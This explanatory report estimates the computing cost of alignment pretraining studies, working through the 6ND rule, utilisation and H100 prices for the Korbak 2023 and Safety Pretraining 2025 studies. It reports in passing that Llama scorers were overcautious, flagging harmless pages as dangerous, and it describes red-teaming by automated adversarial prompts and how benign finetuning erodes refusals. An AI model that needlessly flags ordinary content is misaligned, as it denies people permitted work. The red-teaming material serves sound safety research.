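# What alignment pretraining studies cost in computing time, and cheaper ways to run them

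## How the cost of a pretraining experiment is counted

An alignment pretraining study changes the text or objective used to pretrain a language model, then tests whether the model behaves differently or lacks some dangerous knowledge. The aim is to make the model safer. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the amount of pretraining text about AI systems and found that extra documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned behaviour less common.

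An alignment pretraining study needs at least two models trained from scratch, one on the altered data and one on ordinary data, with everything else the same. Without the second model, researchers couldn't tell the effect of the altered data from what any model of that size would do anyway. They can't just train a finished model further, because it has already been trained on the text whose influence is in question. This makes the method more expensive than most safety research, which uses models that someone else has paid to train.

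### Parameters, tokens and the 6ND rule

The amount of computation needed to train a model depends mostly on N, its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads during training. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication. Computing centres and cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor used for one hour.

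Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer, the standard design for language models, is multiplying inputs by matrices of parameters. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, therefore takes about 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters.

The backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter so that the prediction improves. At every layer this takes two calculations: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own turn. Each is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass costs about 4N. Over D tokens, the total C is:

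C = 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and it remains the usual one. It leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a second term for attention, making the computation per token 6N + 12LHQT. T is the length of the text the model reads at once, L is the number of layers, H is the number of attention heads in each layer, and Q is the size of each head.

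For a model of 1 billion parameters with 16 layers, a width (H times Q) of 2,048 and texts of 2,048 tokens, this formula adds about 0.8 billion FLOPs for attention to the 6 billion per token, or 13%. Kaplan and colleagues give a version of the attention term that is half as large. The share can be much smaller. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it at about 2% of that model's pretraining, where a masking scheme confined attention to single documents.

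It is also somewhat unclear which parameters N should include. The input table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, requires no multiplication because the model only looks up a row. The output table is the same size, but the model has to multiply by it to score every possible next token. These tables matter little in a large model, but they make up 15% to 67% of all parameters in the small models used in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026).

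The estimates in the following sections use total parameters, which is the simplest count and the one most papers publish. In the 1-billion-parameter example, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the input table holds a tenth of the parameters, so 6ND overstates the matrix arithmetic by about a tenth. This roughly offsets the attention term that 6ND leaves out. The two errors may not cancel for much smaller models or much longer texts.

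### From FLOPs to GPU-hours

A chip's peak speed is the rate at which it could do arithmetic if it were never idle. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, the peak is 312 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOPs per second) for Nvidia's A100 and 989 for its successor, the H100. The newer B300 reaches 2,250.

No real run gets close to the peak. Chips wait for data to arrive from memory and for results from other chips. Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, is the share of the peak that goes into arithmetic the model strictly needs. It gives the conversion:

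GPU-hours = 6ND ÷ (peak speed × MFU × 3,600)

MFU differs from the "GPU utilisation" percentage that monitoring tools display. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that GPU utilisation can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip that is mostly moving data still counts as busy. A researcher who puts the monitoring figure into the formula will greatly underestimate how long the run will take.

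Published values of MFU vary widely. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti et al., 2022) reports 56.3% for a trillion-parameter model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pretraining on B300 chips, but slow warm-up after restarts lowered the average to 18%, so the same work took about a sixth more hours. *Innata-0* (2026) reports 25% for the transformer in a video-generating system, on chips with the same peak speed as the H100.

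The MFU formula counts only necessary arithmetic, but many runs do extra arithmetic to save memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations, and for a large model these can exceed the chip's memory. Activation checkpointing stores only some of the activations and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them. In its fullest form, it repeats the whole forward pass, so the chip performs 2ND + 2ND + 4ND = 8ND operations, a third more than the 6ND that the formula counts.

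Hardware FLOPs utilisation, or HFU, includes the work that checkpointing repeats. A run with full checkpointing and an HFU of 40% has an MFU of only 30%, so dividing 6ND by the HFU would give too few hours. Some papers use a multiplier well above 6. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study that filtered hazardous biology out of the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models, uses 8.32. A multiplier that high usually means the count includes operations that 6ND leaves out, so the figure may not be directly comparable with those from other papers.

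Checkpointing can add less than a third to the computation. Korthikanti and colleagues recomputed only the part of the attention step that uses a lot of memory but little arithmetic. Their ratio of hardware to model FLOPs is about 1 + s/6h, where s is the length of the text and h is the width of the model. On their trillion-parameter model, the HFU was 57.0%, barely above the MFU. The extra work is proportionally larger for small models, at about 17% when the width and text length are both 2,048, as in the example above.

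### One run, worked through

To compare studies that used different machines, the following sections convert their arithmetic into a common unit, the reference H100-hour. It stands for one H100 working for an hour at 40% MFU:

989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 FLOPs

The conventional 40% suits an ordinary dense model on a well-tuned setup, but the two 2026 figures above suggest that many teams will do worse. When a paper reports the GPU-hours actually used, that number is better evidence than any conversion.

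Consider a model of 1 billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, or about 84 reference H100-hours. A server with eight H100s would finish in ten and a half hours. Fifteen such runs take about 1,260 hours, which would occupy the same server for most of a week. The estimate moves in inverse proportion to utilisation:

| MFU | One run (H100-hours) | Fifteen runs (H100-hours) |
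|---|---|---|
| 20% | 169 | 2,530 |
| 40% (reference) | 84 | 1,260 |
| 50% | 67 | 1,010 |

Software that runs at 20% MFU instead of 40% doubles the GPU-hours, as much as training every model twice. The choice of chip matters too, though less than peak speeds suggest. At 40% MFU, the same run needs about 267 hours on an A100. On a B300 at the 21% MFU that the Beam team reached, it needs about 70 hours, only a sixth fewer than on the reference H100, even though the B300 has more than twice the peak speed.

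### From one run to a whole study

The computing time for a run covers training one model from start to finish. A study can easily take ten or twenty times as much, because its total includes all the computing behind the published result.

Most of the difference comes from the number of models. Suppose a team compares four versions of the training text. Two models trained on identical text still differ a little by chance, so the team trains each version three times from different random starting values, which makes twelve runs. The search for a good learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and a run ruined by a bug add three more, for a total of fifteen. The study has then used 1,260 hours, though the paper might mention only the 84 hours of a single run. Failed runs are the hardest for an outsider to estimate because they don't appear in the final comparison.

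Preparing the data can take more compute than training the model. A team that wants to remove dangerous documents first has to find them, often by having another model score the whole collection. Scoring needs only a forward pass, which takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. If a model with M parameters scores the same text that a model with N parameters trains on, the scoring takes M/(3N) times the compute of one training run. A small classifier with 100 million parameters could score the example's 20 billion tokens in about 3 reference H100-hours. A language model with 8 billion parameters would need about 225 H100-hours, nearly three times as many as training the 1-billion-parameter model. The team has to score the data only once, however many models it then trains on the result.

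The computing time needed to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another language model, is calculated the same way. Utilisation is lower, though, because the model writes one token at a time and the chip spends much of each step fetching parameters from memory. A 70-billion-parameter model performs about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs to write a billion tokens, slightly more than the whole example run. At an assumed 10% utilisation, this takes nearly 400 H100-hours, but the actual utilisation depends heavily on how many texts the model writes in parallel.

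After pretraining, every model in the comparison goes through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and then evaluation. Post-training is hard to skip in a study meant to draw conclusions about the assistants people use, because Tice and colleagues found that the effects of their altered text were weaker after it, though they persisted. Light post-training of the example model, on another 100 million tokens, takes less than half an H100-hour. Multiple-choice tests take almost no computing time at this size, but generating long written answers and having a second, larger model grade them can take a noticeable amount.

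### What an H100-hour costs

H100 rental prices fell for two years and then began to rise. The average price went from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, according to *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand H100s had sold out by then and that one-year contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March.

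By late 2026, the hourly price of renting an H100 varied considerably between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions at specialised GPU clouds stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate across 34 providers was $3.53.

A provider's own price list is easier to check. In November 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed the H100 SXM, the version with the full 989 teraFLOP/s, from $2.69 an hour on Runpod's community service, at $4.39 on its standard service, and at $4.79 in a cluster of linked servers. The PCIe version is cheaper, at $1.99 to $2.89 an hour, but it is slower, so each hour provides less computation.

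AWS, the largest cloud company, charges more. Before a price revision due in October 2026, its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* page listed reserved H100s at $4.72 to $5.19 an hour, depending on the region. The Ohio rate was $5.19, up from the equivalent of $3.93 in a March 2025 example on the same page. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an October 2026 update, lists AWS's H100s at $5.97, but this may be a mix-up, since AWS had been charging the same amount for the newer H200.

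Dollar estimates from here on assume $2.70 to $4.80 per H100-hour, which covers Runpod's rates for the SXM version. At those prices, one run of the example costs about $230 to $400, and the fifteen-run study costs about $3,400 to $6,100, not counting data preparation. At 20% utilisation, the study would cost twice as much.

The range reflects prices at one point in time. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), published on a Korean news site, reported that an index of H100 rental prices from the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026. Later in the year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that rental rates were falling. GPU-hours are therefore safer to plan with than dollar amounts, which will need to be recalculated.

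### How many tokens a model should read

The 20 billion tokens in the example come from a rule of thumb of 2022. For any fixed budget of FLOPs, a team can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. The compute-optimal choice is the one that gives the lowest loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose paper is best known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, described the loss with a formula:

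L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. The second term, A/N^α, shrinks as the model grows, and the third, B/D^β, shrinks as the model trains on more text, both with diminishing returns. The goal is to minimize L while keeping 6ND equal to the compute budget. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) addresses the same problem for models of spoken language. At the optimum, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so shifting a little compute toward either a larger model or more text would not lower the loss.

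The fitted values of α and β were close, which means that N and D should grow at about the same pace. In practice this came to roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song traced much of the disagreement to the parameter count discussed above. Kaplan's team had left out the vocabulary tables and had worked with small models, where those tables make up a larger share of the parameters.

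Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6N × 20N = 120N^2 floating-point operations, so doubling the model's size quadruples the compute. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained this way would take about 4,000 reference H100-hours, compared with 84 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

Developers have since trained models on far more tokens than the 2022 rule prescribes. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or close to 1,900 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best model for a given training budget, but a company also has to run the model afterwards, which takes 2N FLOPs per token. Training past the optimum still lowers the loss, though more slowly, so a smaller model can match a larger, compute-optimal one. The smaller model takes more compute to train but less to run.

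Researchers who will never serve a model to the public have a different reason to go past 20 tokens per parameter: their models must be good enough to understand the test questions. Otherwise, a comparison between two versions of the training text will show no difference, whatever effect the data had. The two models must also be the same size and train on the same amount of text, but they don't need the lowest possible loss. Training on more text is a straightforward way to make a model good enough, and for a fixed model size, the computing time rises in proportion to the amount of text. At a trillion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model takes about 4,200 reference H100-hours, which is fifty times as much as the example run and slightly more than a compute-optimal model of 6.9 billion parameters.

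## Pretraining with human feedback: a study at 124 million parameters

In an early alignment pretraining study, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained 18 small models to test whether a model could learn from undesirable text without imitating it. By the 6ND rule, training all 18 takes about 31 reference H100-hours, well under half the time needed for the single billion-parameter run in the previous section.

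The models share the design of GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The team trained each one on 3.32 billion tokens, about 27 per parameter. They compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use feedback on the text. They tested all six methods on three tasks, which gives the 18 combinations.

Although the paper speaks of human feedback, nobody rated the training text by hand. Each task had an automatic scorer:

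- For toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was rude or offensive. The text was 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection.
- For personal information, a tool called Scrubadub counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in the same kind of text.
- For Python style, a checker counted violations of PEP8, the language's style guide, in 1.5 million Python files.

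### The five feedback objectives

The most successful objective was conditional training, which leaves the bad text in but labels it. It works as follows:

1. Split every document into sentences, or into lines if it is code, and score each one.
2. Put a "good" marker in front of each sentence that passes a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the rest. A random 1% get no marker, which slightly improved the model's general ability.
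3. Train the model in the ordinary way, so that it learns to predict the text that follows each marker.
4. When generating text, start with the "good" marker and prevent the model from writing "bad" ones.

The model therefore learns from all the text but produces the kind that followed "good". A co-author wrote in the comments on a LessWrong post, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, that only about the safest 5% of sentences tended to get the "good" marker.

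Filtering, the simplest alternative, drops whole documents with poor average scores. The study kept the best 25% of documents, according to the same comments, and trained on them about four times to reach the same number of tokens. Unlikelihood training keeps the bad sentences but trains the model to make their words less probable. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution to training by exp(R/β), where R is the sentence's score and β controls how strongly scores matter. Advantage-weighted regression replaces R with the difference between the score and the model's own running estimate of it.

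All of these make one forward and one backward pass over the same number of tokens, with little extra arithmetic, so the 18 runs take practically the same computing time.

### Results

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 short texts from each model and scored them with the same tool that had scored the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower. The conditional training score was still falling when training ended.

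To check how much ability the models lost, the team measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. No other objective beat conditional training on both measures in any of the three tasks. Filtering did better on Python style alone, but it reduced ability more than any other objective on two tasks. The two regression methods barely improved on ordinary pretraining. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but poorly on the other two tasks.

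Conditional training also roughly matched ordinary pretraining on standard language tests. It fell behind on HumanEval, a test of writing working Python programs. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining there, and only on one of the two measures used.

The feedback-trained models also resisted attacks better. Over ten rounds, another language model wrote prompts meant to draw out bad responses, building on the prompts that had worked best so far. Conditional training kept toxicity and leaks of personal information up to ten times lower than ordinary pretraining did. But the responses of all the feedback-trained models kept getting worse from round to round with no clear plateau, so more rounds would probably have drawn out even worse responses.

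For alignment pretraining, the most important comparison is between using feedback from the start and adding it late. The team took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used the feedback objectives for the remainder, about 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens. These models did worse on all three tasks than conditional training from the start. On personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, while the best late-feedback scores were 0.0018 with the longer finetuning and 0.0023 with the shorter.

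The shorter comparison is less fair than the longer one, because a model that has never seen the "good" and "bad" markers has to learn them first. The paper reports a notable drop in both alignment and ability over the first 100 million tokens after the markers are introduced, which is a third of the 300-million-token phase. The longer comparison shows a smaller difference. The team also tried reinforcement learning, a common way of training assistants on feedback, but left it out because its results weren't competitive. The study is therefore good evidence that early feedback works better than late feedback of the same kind, but weaker evidence that it works better than the methods AI companies use.

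### What the published runs cost

One run takes 6 × 1.24 × 10^8 × 3.32 × 10^9 ≈ 2.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, or 1.7 reference H100-hours. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a run costs about $5 to $8.

The late-feedback comparison covered five objectives on three tasks, so it needed 15 runs at each of the two lengths. Each longer run is equivalent to half a full run and each shorter one to about a tenth, so together they add nearly nine full runs. This brings the total for the published results to the equivalent of about 27 full runs.

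A real run of this size would almost certainly use more GPU-hours than calculated from the reference rate, because small models and small batches give the chip too little arithmetic at each step to keep it busy. For its code-writing project *CodeParrot*, Hugging Face trained a 110-million-parameter model on 25 to 30 billion tokens in about a day on 16 A100s, an MFU of only 4% to 5%. The table uses 5% and 20% as a plausible range for A100s, and every figure in it is an estimate.

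| | Reference H100-hours | A100-hours at 20% MFU | A100-hours at 5% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1.7 | 11 | 44 |
| 18 pretraining runs | 31 | 198 | 792 |
| 30 late-feedback runs | 15 | 97 | 390 |
| All published runs | 47 | 295 | 1,180 |

The paper's acknowledgements include New York University's high-performance computing centre, but the paper doesn't appear to report GPU-hours. The README in Tomasz Korbak's code repository, *tomekkorbak/pretraining-with-human-feedback* (2023), lists the 18 models but not the hardware used to train them.

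The public pages for two of the models suggest that each was trained on one chip. The model card for tomekkorbak's *goofy_pasteur*, which had ordinary pretraining on the toxicity data, lists 16 texts per chip, with four such groups combined into a batch of 64. That total is only possible with one chip. *curious-mle*, a Python-style model, has 32 texts per chip and two groups, which also means one chip.

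Upload dates put an upper limit on the training time. Co-author Kejian Shi created the page for *mighty-mle* (kejian, 2022), a model pretrained on Python in the ordinary way, on 2 December 2022 and uploaded the finished model the next day. The page for *blissful_leakey* (tomekkorbak, 2023), a personal-information model, was created on 19 January 2023, and the run was finished by the next day. Both runs therefore took less than 48 hours. If they used one chip each and the other runs were about as fast, the published results took at most about 1,300 GPU-hours, whatever the chip was. Finishing within 48 hours on an A100 requires an MFU of at least 4.6%, which is close to what CodeParrot achieved.

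### The hidden cost of hyperparameter sweeps

To choose settings for the final runs, the team tried a fixed set of learning rates and batch sizes for every combination of task and objective. Where an objective had settings of its own, such as a threshold, the team repeated the search for each value it considered. The paper gives the chosen settings but not how many the team tried or how long the trial runs lasted.

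The winning settings for the pretraining runs include three learning rates and three batch sizes, so a full grid search would have tried at least nine combinations for each pair of task and objective. With 18 pairs, that is at least 162 trial runs. If the team also tried three values of each feedback objective's own settings, the minimum rises to 432.

How long the trials ran matters just as much. The team chose learning rates and batch sizes by training loss, which a short run can reveal. It chose thresholds by the quality of generated text, which is harder to judge early. The public pages suggest that the team ran both short and nearly full-length trials. One conditional-training variant, kejian's *final-cond-25-0.25*, ran for 50,000 of the full 50,354 steps. Another, kejian's *final-cond-10-0.01*, has checkpoints only up to step 15,000, or 30% of a run.

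Two extra runs that aren't among the 18 released models, *blissful_leakey* and tomekkorbak's *serene_ardinghelli* (2023), also reached the final step. A third, *sharp_goldberg*, was set up for a full run of conditional training at the published toxicity threshold.

The next table estimates the computing time for the whole study under three assumptions. The estimates include a sweep of nine settings for the late-feedback runs, stopped at the same fraction of their length.

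| Assumed sweep | Sweep, in run-equivalents | Whole study, reference H100-hours | Whole study, A100-hours at 20% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine settings per pair, stopped at 10% | 24 | 90 | 560 |
| Nine settings for each of three objective configurations, stopped at 30% | 150 | 310 | 2,000 |
| The same, run to the end | 510 | 930 | 5,900 |

The middle case is the most plausible, though there is little evidence for it. In that case, the whole study took more than six times as much computing time as its published runs. The true figure could be higher than even the last row, because two of the objectives have two settings each and the team may have tried more than three configurations. At 5% MFU, all the A100 figures would be four times as high.

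Studies that compare training objectives need a separate hyperparameter sweep for each one, because a new objective can look worse just because its learning rate is wrong. A study that changes only the training text can often use the same settings throughout. Anyone repeating this experiment can skip most of this searching, since the repository includes the final settings for every run.

### Is scoring the text cheap?

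Korbak and colleagues argue that scoring takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the scorer can be much smaller than the model and can run at low numerical precision.

The study's own toxicity scorer, Detoxify, has 124 million parameters, the same as the models. Scoring 3.32 billion tokens with it takes about 8.2 × 10^17 FLOPs, or 0.6 reference H100-hours, a third of a training run. If we leave out Detoxify's input table, which holds almost a third of its parameters, the true share is nearer a quarter. Uneven sentence lengths could raise the actual hours again. The Python checker applies fixed rules and needs no GPU.

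The claim doesn't hold for a single small run, but it holds for the study as a whole because the team could use the same scores in every toxicity run. Those runs add up to about nine run-equivalents, so scoring added less than 4%, and counting the sweeps reduces the share further.

Model size affects scoring's share of the computing time even more. Scoring text with Detoxify for a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about 0.6% of the computing time of one training run. One LessWrong reader guessed 10%, assuming a scorer from the previous generation of language models. By the formula in the previous section, 10% corresponds to a scorer about 30% as large as the model being trained. Subtler qualities than rudeness may well need a scorer of that size, which would increase the computing time for scoring accordingly.

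### What the small scale left untested

A 124-million-parameter model can't hold a useful conversation or follow complicated instructions, so the team could test whether a model swears or leaks an email address, but not whether it deceives a user or pursues a goal of its own. Toxicity and code style are also unusually easy to score sentence by sentence. Because the same tool scored the training text and the results, a model could do well by learning what the scorer misses.

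The team did not train any of the models to be assistants. They finetuned them on language-understanding tasks to measure ability, not to see whether the lower toxicity survived, so the effect of later training on early alignment remained an open question.

The study also provides little evidence about how much results vary by chance between runs. The repository lists one model for each combination of task and objective, and every model card that records a random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) lists 42. A 13-fold drop in toxicity is unlikely to be luck, but the smaller gaps between objectives might be. Training each combination with three seeds would have added 36 runs, or 62 reference H100-hours. Today's faster recipes for small GPT-style models would need less.

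The team also didn't test whether the results hold for larger models. When a LessWrong reader asked about models with billions of parameters, an author replied that the team wasn't sure, and that the steady improvement with more data was at best weak evidence that the results would hold. Repeating the 18 runs with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take about 3,100 reference H100-hours, or roughly $8,400 to $15,000, not counting any sweeps.

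## Safety Pretraining: 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens

The 2023 study left open whether taking safety into account in pretraining would also make larger models safer, and whether the effect would last once the models were trained as assistants. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) addressed both questions with models of 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as large as those in the 2023 study. Each training run used 600 billion tokens, about 180 times as much text, so it took roughly 2,500 times as much computation.

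The team, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, named its models SafeLM and trained at least eight versions. By the estimates below, preparing the text took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as much computing time as training one model.

### How the team changed the training text

SafeLM has the same design as SmolLM2, a small open model from Hugging Face, and trains on a similar mixture of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The team scored web pages for safety from 0 (suitable for all audiences) to 5 (hate speech and the promotion of serious crimes). A page with mild profanity scores 1, and a page with slurs or extremist beliefs scores 4.

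Two scorers rated the text, and the team used the higher score. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model that followed a written rubric, and the other was a much smaller classifier trained on ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Taking the higher score catches more unsafe pages but also flags more harmless ones. The team had also tried Meta's Llama models as scorers but found them far too cautious. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

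What happened next depended on the score:

- **Score 0:** The team kept the page as it was.
- **Scores 1 to 3:** Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the page for a young audience, for example as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between parent and child. The rewrite had to keep the facts, explain why the subject was sensitive and make every sentence safe to read in isolation. A page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
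- **Scores 4 and 5:** A model turned the page into a dialogue in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, gives a reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative. Llama-3.1-8B then turned such dialogues into short articles about the ethical point, which the team called moral education.

The fullest version of the training text also contains unsafe passages with copies of a warning marker inserted at random positions, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. The marker signals unsafe text, unlike the "good" marker in the 2023 study. A search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations of a response and checks how likely the model is to produce the marker after each one. It drops the half where the marker is most likely and proceeds with the most probable of the remaining continuations.

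The markers add almost no computation to training, but running the finished model with SafeBeam takes more. With ten continuations at a time, the setting used in a later study, SafeBeam takes at least ten times as much computation as generating a single response.

### Attack success after harmless finetuning

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. The team first gave every model the same kind of post-training, including examples of refusals. This brought the rate down to 1.6% even for the model pretrained on raw text, so the pretraining data seemed to make little difference at that stage.

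The team then finetuned the models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with no connection to safety. Developers routinely adapt models in this way, and earlier research had shown that it can wear away a model's refusals. The differences between the models were now large:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after finetuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
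| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 23.0% (20.0% in the paper's text) |
| The same, plus warning markers and SafeBeam | about 8% |

Removing all unsafe text made the model slightly less safe than training it on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues argue that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the gap is only five points and seems to come from comparing one model of each kind.

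The paper's charts give 23.0% for the moral-education step in two places, but its discussion of the results gives 20.0%, so the higher figure is more likely to be right. Neither figure supports the team's claim that moral education brought the largest gain. Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points and the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5, while moral education lowered it by at most 5.1.

The last row changes both the training text and the way the model generates its answers. The headline result in the version Maini and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, therefore includes the effect of switching from ordinary generation to SafeBeam. The fall from 38.8% to 23.0% is a fairer measure of the effect of the training data alone.

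The team also tried adding the markers only during post-training of an ordinary model. The attack success rate after the mathematics finetuning was then about 30%, almost four times as high as with markers in pretraining. Korbak and colleagues found a similar result for feedback introduced late in training, but this model was large enough to act as a simple assistant.

None of the data changes did much harm to general ability. The average over nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw text and 42.9% with rewriting, refusals and moral education. But the models were weak, scoring 27% to 29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, and solving at most 8% of the GSM8K problems. The study can show whether models this weak refuse harmful requests, but not how more capable models would behave.

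### What one run took

The model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, published on Hugging Face by the research group behind the study, gives 600 billion tokens as the length of training. That makes about 350 tokens per parameter, far beyond the 20 of the compute-optimal rule. The arithmetic comes to:

6 × 1.7 × 10^9 × 6 × 10^11 ≈ 6.1 × 10^21 FLOPs

This equals about 4,300 reference H100-hours. The card lists the batch size, learning rate and random seed but not the hardware, and the paper doesn't appear to report it either.

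In a follow-up paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens with the same software. They report using 32 H100s for roughly six to seven days per model, or about 4,600 to 5,400 H100-hours. That implies an MFU of 32% to 37%, a little below the reference rate of 40%.

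Two unrelated projects trained models of about this size, and their GPU-hours give similar totals when scaled to 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 790 hours for 100 billion tokens on GH200s, whose GPUs have about the same peak speed as the H100. At that rate, a SafeLM run would take about 4,700 hours. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports 1,536 H100-hours for a 1.6-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens, which scales to about 6,100 hours. The reference estimate of 4,300 hours is therefore somewhat low. At the rental prices assumed earlier, the hours that Sam and colleagues report would cost about $12,000 to $26,000 per run.

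### How many runs the study needed

Each of the six models in the results table needed its own pretraining run. The team also compared markers at 3%, 5% and 10% of a passage's length and found that 5% worked best. The 5% model is already in the table, so this test added two runs, for a total of eight. Adding markers only in post-training needed no new pretraining, since the team could start from the raw-text model.

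Model names on the group's Hugging Face page, locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, suggest that the ablations (the versions with some ingredients left out) weren't much shorter than the main run. The names of the raw-text model and of models apparently marked 5% and 10% all include "600B". Much shorter ablations would have made the total far lower. The page lists 180 models, but many are finetuned copies that share a base model, so the number of pretraining runs can't be inferred from that count.

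Eight full runs come to about 34,400 reference H100-hours. At the speed Sam and colleagues report, they would take 36,900 to 43,000 H100-hours, which would cost $100,000 to $206,000 to rent. There were probably more than eight runs. One listed name suggests a model trained on raw text with markers, a combination missing from the published comparison, and failed runs wouldn't appear on the page.

Post-training takes little computing time compared with pretraining. Sam and colleagues report that finetuning took about 16 H100-hours (4 H100s for 4 hours), and they ran their evaluations on a single cheaper chip.

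### What it took to score and rewrite the text

Scoring 600 billion tokens with Qwen 2.5-7B (about 7.6 billion parameters) would take about 9.1 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 6,400 reference H100-hours. That is one and a half times as much compute as training a SafeLM model. The small classifier (about 137 million parameters) could process the same text in about 115 H100-hours.

The amount of text the team scored is less certain. The paper's abstract gives 600 billion tokens as the amount filtered, but the annotated web collection that locuslab released has 176 million rows. Assuming each row is one page of 1,000 to 1,200 tokens, that is about 200 billion tokens. The rest of a 600-billion-token run could be code, mathematics, synthetic text and repeated passes over the same pages, none of which would need a new safety score. If so, scoring with Qwen took about 2,100 hours, half as many as a training run.

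The figures for rewriting are also hard to reconcile. Maini and colleagues describe SafeWeb, the collection of rewritten pages, as containing 100 billion tokens, but they also mention a synthetic dataset of 300 billion. The released version has 14.8 million rows, so the average rewrite would have to be nearly 7,000 tokens long to reach 100 billion, which is long for a short talk aimed at schoolchildren. At 1,000 tokens each, the total would be only about 15 billion. The release may be just part of what the team generated.

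The table below gives estimates for both readings. They assume 40% utilisation for scoring and, as before, 10% for generating text. For the 1.65 million refusal dialogues and 2.81 million moral-education texts, they also assume 500 tokens each and the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Amounts given in the paper | H100-hours | Amounts inferred from released data | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
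| Scoring with Qwen 2.5-7B | 600 billion tokens | 6,400 | 200 billion tokens | 2,100 |
| Scoring with the small classifier | 600 billion tokens | 115 | 200 billion tokens | 40 |
| Rewriting with Llama-3.1-8B | 100 billion tokens | 4,500 | 15 billion tokens | 670 |
| Refusals and moral education | not given | 100 | 2.2 billion tokens | 100 |
| Total | | 11,100 | | 2,900 |

These totals leave out some work. The model has to process each original page before rewriting it, which could add about a quarter to the rewriting time. The scoring rubric is several hundred words long, and processing it again for every page could add well over half to the scoring time, though most software for running language models can process a shared prompt once and reuse the result. The team also tested prompts on models of up to 70 billion parameters before choosing the 8-billion-parameter model.

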